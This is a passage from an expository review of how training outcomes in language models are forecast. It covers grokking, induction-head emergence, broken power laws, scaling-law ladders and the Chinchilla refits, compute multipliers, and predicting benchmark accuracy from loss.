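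The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400 the angle method grew and the new measure began to improve, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the memorised solution faded and the test loss suddenly dropped. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, because the angle method solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation does.

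Their measure therefore moved thousands of epochs before the jump, but nobody could have calculated it during the run, because it depends on the five frequencies, which they found by studying the finished network. They state that they can't predict when such a jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, says that progress measures are typically applied this way, after the fact.

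Other researchers have looked for early signs of grokking. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that certain slow oscillations in the learning curve during the first few epochs indicate whether a network will grok if training continues long enough. Loss and accuracy are little help once the flat stretch has begun. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) notes that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so.

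False alarms are common with signals taken from inside the network. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that a measure of the loss surface's curvature grew before grokking, but it grew in much the same way in networks trained without weight decay, which never generalised. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures of hidden progress that don't require analysing the particular task but are harder to interpret.

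Grokking also needs unusual conditions. Power and colleagues found that it was typical when the dataset was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. Their million steps amounted to about 110,000 passes over fewer than 5,000 equations. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a weaker form and with a slightly non-standard setup.

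Large language models see most of their text about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model, and found no general jump. But when the researchers matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, they found that accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for harder material.

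This result comes partly from the method. Li and colleagues mainly kept questions that the model was answering correctly and consistently by the end of training, and grouped them by when it began to do so. Each group therefore had to improve at some point. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) criticises other research on large mixture-of-experts models for doing this, because it makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the change.

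### Induction heads

Some abilities appear suddenly in ordinary pretraining, and the best-known example is copying from context. A transformer has many attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Kowalska" followed "Marta" earlier in the text, the head makes "Kowalska" more likely after the next "Marta". An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records, at each token, which token came before it.

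Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested checkpoints of five models from Pythia, a public family of language models, on random sequences that occur twice. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the models predicted the second occurrence only 0.02 nats better than the first. At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 nats. The previous-token head, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one, had already formed at the earlier checkpoint. In two generations of OLMo, another public family, this head also formed before the copying ability appeared.

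All five Pythia models made the jump at the same checkpoint, so they can't show whether the warning sign predicts the timing of an individual run. Howe therefore trained 30 tiny transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the previous-token head crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. Runs in which the head formed early also learned to copy early. With the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, when the jump was practically under way.

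Howe then tried to make the rule fail by using a language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself. In ten runs where induction heads couldn't form, the previous-token head still formed, producing ten false alarms. Requiring an early rise in copying as well removed all ten. Halving the learning rate or the batch size also more than doubled the 975-step gap. A proportional rule worked better, with copying arriving at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appears. In a final test on five new runs, the intervals based on this rule contained every result.

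This is the clearest evidence that a sudden change can be forecast during a run, but it comes from a single-author preprint on very small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already knew. Someone forecasting a less well understood ability has no known component to watch.

### Smooth averages of uneven curves

A smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. If one token in a thousand abruptly becomes 3 nats easier to predict, the average loss falls by 0.003 nats, which is too little to notice in a noisy log. If hundreds of such changes happen at different times, the average declines smoothly.

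Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on a million individual tokens, rather than only the average, through 222 checkpoints of each of their five training runs. The tokens came from text the models hadn't trained on. Many of the loss curves drop suddenly, and others rise suddenly, including some for tokens that the model had learned to predict and later "forgot". The models learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less.

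The changes were surprisingly consistent across the five runs, although each used a different random seed and data order. The models also passed through similar stages. Their predictions most resembled a table of word frequencies at around step 1,000, then a table of two-token sequences, and so on up to five-token sequences. A change that looks abrupt in one run may therefore be predictable from an earlier run of the same recipe.

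### How far breaks undermine a forecast

The case against trusting early curves is based on grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy. For the first tenth of the division experiment, test accuracy looks much like that of a network that will never generalise. A smooth formula can fit such a stretch perfectly whether or not a jump follows, so a good fit is no evidence against one.

The usual reply is that breaks are rare or small in the average loss of large pretraining runs. Tissue and colleagues report that their smooth formula closely fits the loss curves of BLOOM (176 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens) and a one-billion-parameter OLMo model (2 trillion tokens). Fitting a finished curve is easier than predicting one, but they also used the formula to predict a run ten times longer than the ones they had fitted, for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.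 On Zhao and colleagues' smooth loss curves, the best forecaster reached a skill score of 0.66 from the first 20% of each curve.

A jump can also come early enough to fall within the observed part of the curve. The Pythia models acquired copying by 2.1 billion tokens and were still training at 67 billion, so the jump came within roughly the first 3% of the run. A forecaster who waited for 20% of the run would already have seen it.

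The reply is convincing for average loss on fresh text. It doesn't cover individual abilities, which can appear between two neighbouring checkpoints, or benchmark scores, which can jump while the loss falls smoothly. It also doesn't cover small datasets that the model sees many times, or runs that fail. No forecaster that Zhao and colleagues tested could reliably identify failing runs in advance. Abilities can also fade. The smallest Pythia model's induction score was 0.93 after the jump but had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

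### Broken power laws

A forecaster can build a change of slope into the formula. A broken power law follows one power law up to a certain amount of training and another afterwards. Caballero and colleagues proposed a smooth version for neural networks in 2022. With one break it is

L(x) = c + a·x^(−b) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f)

The break is at d, and f sets how gradual it is. Well before the break, the last factor is very close to 1, which leaves the ordinary power law with exponent b. Well after it, the exponent is b + g. Progress speeds up relative to the old law if g is positive and slows down if g is negative. Each further break adds a factor with three more constants.

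A broken power law can describe a finished curve with a bend very well, but it can't reveal a bend that lies beyond the data. An example is the power law from the earlier three-point fit, 2.00 + 1.60·x^(−0.415) with x in thousands of steps, with a sharp break added at 8,000 steps (f = 0.1).

| Change in exponent at 8,000 steps | Loss at 4,000 steps | Loss at 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper (g = 0.4) | 2.90 | 2.38 |
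| No break (g = 0) | 2.90 | 2.51 |
| Nearly flat (g = −0.4) | 2.90 | 2.67 |

At 4,000 steps the three curves differ by less than 0.0001 nats, so least squares can't distinguish them. AIC would choose the curve without a break because it has fewer parameters, but this shows only that the observed part can be fitted without one. To estimate g, the forecaster needs measurements from beyond 8,000 steps or evidence from outside the curve, such as an earlier run that bent at the same place.

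### What a forecaster can check

The learning-rate schedule is the easiest to check. The forecaster needs to know the planned rate for every remaining step and whether the observed curve includes any of the decay. If it doesn't, a law that accounts for the schedule, with constants from an earlier run, is a better choice than a curve fitted to this run alone. The configuration and code may also specify changes to the data or the training objective later in the run.

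A forecaster can check for repetition by dividing the tokens used so far, and the total planned, by the size of the dataset. If the current ratio is below 1 and the planned ratio is well above 1, the early curve contains no evidence about overfitting, and the forecast needs a wider interval. Loss on held-out text needs its own curve, because training loss can keep falling through memorisation.

Tests that take little compute can be run at every checkpoint to show changes that the average hides. For example, testing a model on repeated random sequences can reveal a change in its ability to copy. The checkpoints need to be frequent. The Pythia jump fell between two checkpoints about a billion tokens apart, so they can't show how abrupt it was. An internal measure used as an alarm must also not go off in runs where the ability never forms. One of Howe's measures seemed to warn of grokking 34,200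 steps ahead, but then gave false alarms on new runs.

The log should include each task's score as well as the average, since an improvement on one task can cancel a decline on another. If an earlier run used the same recipe, the forecaster can compare each task's score in the two runs at the same point in training and check which scores changed suddenly later in the earlier run.

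## Predicting a large run from smaller ones

Before a run starts, when there is no early curve to extend, a developer can train a series of small models and fit a formula to their final losses. The formula can then be used to estimate how good a larger model would be, or whether ten times more data would be worth the cost. These formulas usually predict well near the sizes of the small runs. Forecasts for a run hundreds of times larger are less reliable, because they depend on tuning and fitting choices that may barely affect how well the formula fits the small runs.

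### From a ladder to a forecast

A ladder starts with a recipe, a set of rules that turns a compute budget into a complete training configuration. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) wrote rules that set the hyperparameters from the model's width and compute budget, because a full search at every size wasn't feasible. They then trained 85 models on each of three datasets, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.

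A ladder usually includes several runs at each compute budget, with different combinations of model size and data. For the same compute, a model half as large can be trained on about twice as much text. The loss is higher if the model is too small, or so large that little compute is left for data. The losses for one budget therefore form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, and the lowest point shows the best combination for that budget.

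The developer then fits a formula to the final losses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the one that most researchers use:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and it should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens; both shrink as power laws as N and D grow.

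The developer gets a forecast by putting the planned N and D into the formula. The formula also gives the best division of a compute budget C between model size and data, with the best model size growing as C^(β/(α+β)). A simpler method fits a power law through the lowest points of the valleys and extends it to a larger budget. Held and colleagues preferred this method because earlier researchers had found it more stable than estimating five constants at once, but it can forecast only runs that use the best division of compute.

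The additive formula keeps the two terms separate, so it assumes that ten times more data lowers the loss by the same amount for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 70 billion. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the terms interact. On 112 high-compute runs left out of the fit, that formula's average error was 0.60%, and the additive formula's was 3.9 times as large. The additive formula also can't represent overfitting, so it suits only runs that use mostly new text.

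### Why the advice on model size changed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use most additional compute for larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

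Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

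Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses before the learning rate had fully decayed, which made short runs look worse than they should have. As a result, smaller models trained for longer seemed best at small budgets, and the data needed appeared to grow too slowly with compute. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship curves slightly at larger sizes.

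Later studies found further causes of the discrepancy. Porian and colleagues resolved it by correcting for the last layer's compute, the length of warmup, and the lack of optimizer tuning at each size. Pearce and Song attributed much of it to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of the parameter count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which describes both studies, also altered Hoffmann's analysis in various ways and found that the advice to scale model size and data together held up.

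### Ten times more data for a 70-billion-parameter model

Researchers can agree on how to divide compute but still disagree on how much more training will help. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted Hoffmann's formula and got quite different constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in Hoffmann's paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01 nats.

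Suppose a developer wants to train a model of Chinchilla's size on 14 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. The model-size term doesn't change, so the gain comes entirely from the data term. With Hoffmann's published constants, this term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163 nats. Ten times more data multiplies it by 10^(−0.28), or 0.525, for a gain of 0.078. The other fits give smaller gains:

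| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at 1.4 trillion tokens | Gain from ten times more tokens | Gain from unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 0.078 | 0.163 |
| Hoffmann, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| Besiroglu | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
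| Besiroglu, with five outlying runs | 1.89 | 463.3 | 0.345 | 12,530 | 0.452 | 2.01 | 0.026 | 0.041 |

The predicted losses at 1.4 trillion tokens are all within 5% of each other, but the largest predicted gain is three times the smallest. The later fits predict smaller gains because they treat more of the loss as something more data can't remove.

Part of the difference comes from rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but the source file of their paper gives 0.2849. Because D is so large, rounding β down raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also minimised the average error over all the runs instead of the sum, which made the values so small that the optimiser stopped too early. The lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains their implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 runs.

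The re-analysis is more credible than Hoffmann's constants because it fits the recovered data better. It also implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas Hoffmann's constants imply about 70.

The difference would have been harder to notice within the ladder's range, whose runs used up to about 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann's unrounded constants give a gain 22% larger than the re-analysis does for an increase from 50 to 500 billion tokens, and 60% larger for an increase from 1.4 to 14 trillion.

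A few hundredths of a nat can matter in practice. By Besiroglu's constants, replacing Gopher's combination of size and data with Chinchilla's lowers the loss by only 0.026 nats, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. A developer deciding whether to pay for ten times more data therefore has good reason to care whether the loss will fall by 0.04 or 0.08 nats.

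### Choosing the runs and the formula

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the fit includes five runs out of 245. These runs trained large models on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar compute. Leaving them out is reasonable for this forecast because the planned model would train on 200 tokens per parameter. Still, dropping runs that a formula fits poorly makes the formula look better, so the forecaster should report both results.

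Removing poor runs can improve predictions of new runs. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to 221 runs of up to 4 billion parameters had an average error of 1.92% on larger models. Removing the 16 runs with the highest losses reduced the error to 1.34%, and fitting a more flexible curved surface reduced it to 0.79%.

More flexible formulas don't always help, however. In another test, the researchers compared formulas with two, three and five constants on the Pythia models. The error on the small models used for fitting fell from 4.7% to 2.7% to 2.1%. On the three largest models, which the fit hadn't used, the error fell with three constants, then rose sharply with five. A close fit to the small models is therefore a poor way to choose between formulas. A better way is to leave out the largest runs, fit each formula to the rest and see which one best predicts the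 runs left out.

The forecaster also has to choose the test text, since loss falls at different rates on different kinds of writing. When Held and colleagues trained on openly licensed text, loss was initially much higher on humanities questions than on science questions, but at 100 times the compute the two were within 5% of each other. A law fitted to the average loss across many kinds of text may therefore be wrong for each kind.

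### Tuning every size

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning is the main reason scaling laws from very small models fail. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. At each size, they trained models with many random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best results.

No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations per size, and with 16 the law was too noisy to estimate. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and became accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Tuning separately for each amount of data halved the squared error on the test model, and letting the learning rate decay cut that error by 98%, but a rough law was visible without either change.

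Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the error left after M random attempts shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. Doubling the attempts therefore reduces the error by 29% if γ is 4 and by 75% if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

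If the smallest models in the ladder are badly tuned, their losses are too high, while the larger models are closer to their best. The fitted line is then too steep, and the forecast for a large run is too optimistic. Thorough tuning is practical at these sizes, since 256 runs of a 34-million-parameter model take about a quarter as much compute as one run of a billion-parameter model.

Even with good tuning, the laws were reliable only up to about ten times the size of the largest model in the fit. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely, and long extrapolations depend mostly on E.

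Lourie and colleagues show how an assumption about performance ceilings can affect a practical decision. Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and a designer can place them before or after each main computation. Placing them before worked better in the small runs. When the researchers let the two designs have different ceilings, the fitted laws predicted that placing the layers after would eventually work better. When they assumed a shared ceiling, the laws predicted that placing the layers before would remain better. The researchers favour placing the layers before, partly because that design performs better in the runs they measured and is easier to tune.

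### Different forecasts from equally good fits

A ladder can also be too small to determine the constants, no matter how carefully the developer tunes it. The standard fitting program searches from a few thousand starting points and keeps the best result. It usually measures errors with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. The program outputs a single set of constants and doesn't show whether very different ones would fit almost as well.

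Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for such alternatives on four published ladders. For each ladder, they ran the standard program, then searched for other constants that matched the ladder at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the ladder's largest budget. Depending on the ladder, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss.

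Some of this range comes from the standard program missing the best fit, with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimization doesn't remove all the ambiguity. On an artificial ladder, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75 in compute.

To find the true range, Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrote the formula so that increasing any constant raises every predicted loss on the ladder. Their program divides the possible constants into boxes. Two opposite corners of each box then give the lowest and highest losses that any constants inside it could predict. If the best fit those limits allow is worse than one already found, the program discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and checks the smaller ones. A similar search gives guaranteed limits on the predictions of all near-best fits for a planned run.

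These large factors in compute correspond to small differences in loss. With Besiroglu's constants, 14 times more well-allocated compute at Chinchilla's scale lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats, and 146 times more lowers it by about 0.09. A forecast of the loss can therefore be fairly accurate even when a claim such as "this recipe saves half the compute" is very uncertain.

### How far beyond the ladder

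Some forecasts have been accurate even for runs much larger than the ones they were based on. Before its 535-billion-parameter run, the Marin project trained a suite of models called Delphi using a single recipe. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, reports that the team preregistered a forecast for the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was based on runs with 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

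Li and Liu compared several methods on this suite, using 81 small runs to predict seven larger ones. The Delphi team's earlier forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats, while a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula to the small runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. Both forecasts were for the same models, so most of the difference came from the forecasting method. Li and Liu reduced the average error to 0.009 by using a network to correct the formula's errors. Their method's error was about 0.005 nats at 3 and 33 times the ladder's largest budget, but rose to 0.032 at 333 times.

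One accurate forecast doesn't settle the problem that Mlodozeniec and Frei describe, because when many different fits are equally good, some will often turn out to be right. The Delphi result is still stronger evidence than a good fit made afterwards, since the team committed to its number in advance. A developer with another ladder would need evidence that the same procedure works there.

*Predict before you train* (2026) applies the approach to particle collisions instead of text, using a ladder of 136 combinations of model size and compute. For each combination, the researchers tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the run with the lowest loss. The fitted law then predicted the loss of five models trained with up to about 100 times more compute. Some of the runs they kept will have had lucky seeds, so a developer who trains the large model only once may get a slightly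 higher loss than the law predicts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that scaling laws are observed patterns and may fail at amounts of compute or data beyond current experience. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. The report cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvement was consistent with scaling laws. Predicting benchmark scores from smaller runs also requires predicting task performance from loss.

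### Methods that help large runs more

A ladder usually assumes that the recipe stays the same. When developers change it, they often describe the benefit as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning their multiplier grows with compute. Such a method may do little in small runs or even make results worse, so a developer who tests it only at small scale could reject something that would help a large model.

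A small difference in exponents is enough to cause this. Suppose the distance to the ceiling is a₁·C^(−b₁) with the old method and a₂·C^(−b₂) with the new one, and both have the same ceiling. Setting the two losses equal gives

compute multiplier = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₁) × C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If b₂ is larger, the multiplier grows as a power of compute.

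*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives a real example, a method that enlarges the model during training. The researchers fitted laws to runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, where the multiplier was 1.6. A 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP matched the predicted curve, and the laws estimate the multiplier at that scale to be 1.8. At 10^25 FLOP, roughly the budget of a modern pretraining run, they predict a multiplier of 2.7.

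These figures imply that the multiplier grows about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, and that the new exponent is only about 4.5% larger than the old one. The measured run supports the first step of this extrapolation, but 10^25 FLOP is about 8,000 times as much compute. The calculation also assumes that both methods share a ceiling. As Lourie's normalization example shows, a small difference in fitted ceilings could eventually outweigh any difference in exponents.

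Scale-dependent methods also complicate claims about how quickly AI software is improving. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a scenario in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant. In many models of this scenario, the outcome depends on

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

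If r is above a threshold, progress accelerates. Estimates of r based on past efficiency growth may be too high, because developers were also increasing their compute, which made methods that work better at larger scale more valuable. The same discoveries would have helped less if hardware had stayed constant.

Davidson's numbers are all made up for illustration. In his first example, a method is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If a company discovered the method while its runs were small but measured the benefit only after a huge increase in compute, it would credit the discovery with a factor of 4, even though most of that came from the larger runs.

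Davidson guesses that companies compare successive models over much shorter periods. In his second example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it calculates an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

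Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small, because compute grows only modestly between one measurement and the next. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, the correction depends on the logarithms of 3.3 and 2.5, and with these invented numbers r falls by about a quarter. That would reverse the conclusion if r had been only slightly above the threshold. The correction would be much smaller for the model-growth method, because the extrapolated laws suggest that tripling the compute would raise its multiplier by only about 5%. Other methods may depend more strongly on scale, and Davidson asks companies to publish the comparisons that would show whether they do.

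## From training loss to performance on tasks

A scaling law fitted to small training runs can forecast a large model's loss well without showing how many exam questions the model will answer correctly or whether the programs it writes will work. To forecast scores, a developer has to either add a second formula that links loss to the score or fit one that goes straight from compute to the score. Both methods have come within a point or two on some benchmarks, but the first has missed by ten points on others. Neither covers what post-training adds later, which OpenAI and Anthropic discussed publicly at the end of 2026.

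### The two-step method

The first step is to predict the model's loss on the task itself. The model reads a question followed by the correct answer, and the task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted this loss from model size and the amount of training data. For each task, they fitted the additive formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed for ordinary loss.

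The second step converts the task loss L into accuracy with a sigmoid:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

When k is negative, accuracy rises as the loss falls, from about b when the loss is very high to about a + b when it is very low. The value of b should be close to the accuracy of guessing, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b.

The sigmoid also determines how much an error in the first step matters. For an invented task with b = 25%, a = 75%, k = −6 and L₀ = 0.8, an error of 0.03 in the predicted loss changes the forecast accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points near the midpoint, but by only a third of a point at a loss of 1.4, where accuracy is still close to chance.

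Bhagia and colleagues trained a ladder of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They used it to predict the task performance of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large models combined.

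The first step had only 16 data points per task, one for each finished model. The second had about 1,400, because every checkpoint has both a loss and an accuracy. The second step also included an artificial point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, because the fit could otherwise break down on tasks where the small models had barely begun to improve. On those tasks, the upper part of the sigmoid comes largely from that assumption.

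### How the ladder forecasts turned out

The results for the larger model, with the gains over the 7-billion-parameter model calculated from the same figures, were:

| Task | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Predicted gain over the 7B model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
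| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Bhagia and colleagues report errors within 2 points for both models on the first four tasks, although the larger model's error was 2.1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described scene continues. On the other four tasks the average error was 6.9 points. The forecasts were worst on the two ARC sets of school science questions, where they were 8 to 11 points too low.

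The main source of these errors differed by task. On ARC-Challenge, the sigmoid's prediction was 5.5% too low when it used the 13-billion-parameter model's actual task loss and 17.5% too low when it used the predicted loss, so most of the error came from the first step. On OpenBookQA, the predicted loss was within 3% of the actual loss, and the sigmoid was the main source of error.

The forecasts were better at predicting the difference between the two large models than at predicting either one's accuracy. The average error in the predicted gain was 0.8 points, compared with 1.75 for assuming no gain, so the forecasts have a skill score of about 0.54 on this step. A ladder whose predictions for two large runs are both several points too low might therefore still help a developer choose between them. The gains are small, though, and some of the measurements are noisy. OpenBookQA has 500 questions,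 so its apparent decline of 0.8 points is a difference of four questions.

The researchers also left out two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models didn't improve steadily on them. They scored the other eight by checking which answer text the model gave the highest probability. In the other common format, the model is given all the options and has to answer with a letter, which language models generally can't do well until they have several billion parameters. The largest ladder model had 1.3 billion, so the ladder models would have provided almost no information about scores in that format.

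### The probability of the wrong options

Task loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct answer, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a main reason why scores are hard to predict. For five model families on twelve benchmarks, the relationship with compute got weaker at each stage of the calculation from the log-probability of the correct answer to the final accuracy, especially once the calculation included the wrong answers.

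Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 3%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options, so it answers wrongly. After more training, the correct option has 4%, so the loss on this answer has fallen by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The model now answers correctly if the wrong option has risen to 3.5%, but still answers wrongly if it has risen to 5%, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

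Wrong options often become more probable as a model improves, because test authors write them to be plausible and the model also learns what kind of text is plausible. To predict accuracy, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong option will change on each question. Averages across questions help only if these changes follow a regular pattern.

An obvious remedy is to include the wrong options in the intermediate measure. Bhagia and colleagues found that this helped on some tasks, but the loss on the correct answer alone worked best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. This may be because each part added to the measure must also be extrapolated.

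### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which researchers call emergence. Small models score near zero or at chance, with no visible trend, while larger models do much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric often produces the jump. If a test gives credit only when every part of a long answer is right, a model can improve steadily on the parts for a long time before its score noticeably rises.

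Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If its chance of success on each step is p, its chance of completing the task is p^10. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln p. Then −ln p falls as a power law in compute, and p approaches 100%.

| Relative compute | Success on one step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|---|
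| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 81% |

Success on a single step improves fastest at the beginning, but success on the whole task improves fastest between 100 and 1,000 units of compute, where it rises by 24 percentage points while success on a single step rises by less than 8. On a test with 200 such tasks, the smallest model would have an 82% chance of solving none, so an evaluator could easily conclude that it had made no progress towards the ability.

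Taking the logarithm makes the curve regular again. The value of −ln(success on all ten) is ten times −ln p, so it also halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 6.93 to 3.47 to 1.73. Someone who had measured the first two success rates accurately could have predicted the third. Measuring a small model's success rate that accurately means giving it thousands of attempts or scoring the steps separately.

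The example assumes that mistakes are independent, which is often unrealistic. A model that learns to notice and correct its errors can improve on long tasks much faster than its success on single steps implies, and one early mistake can ruin every later step. Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that a different metric sometimes makes an emergent ability look gradual, while other researchers have found breakthroughs that remain under a different metric. In the Pythia models, copying appeared suddenly even though the measure was already continuous.

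People who use a model usually need the whole task done, so the jump in the right-hand column affects them even if a smoother metric could have predicted it. To forecast when a model will be able to complete a ten-step cyberattack, a regulator should measure its success on the single steps, but the date that matters is when it can complete all ten, which is what the right-hand column tracks.

### From compute straight to the score

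OpenAI relied on the logarithm of success for a well-known early forecast. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions for HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a computer grades by running the code. The company fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

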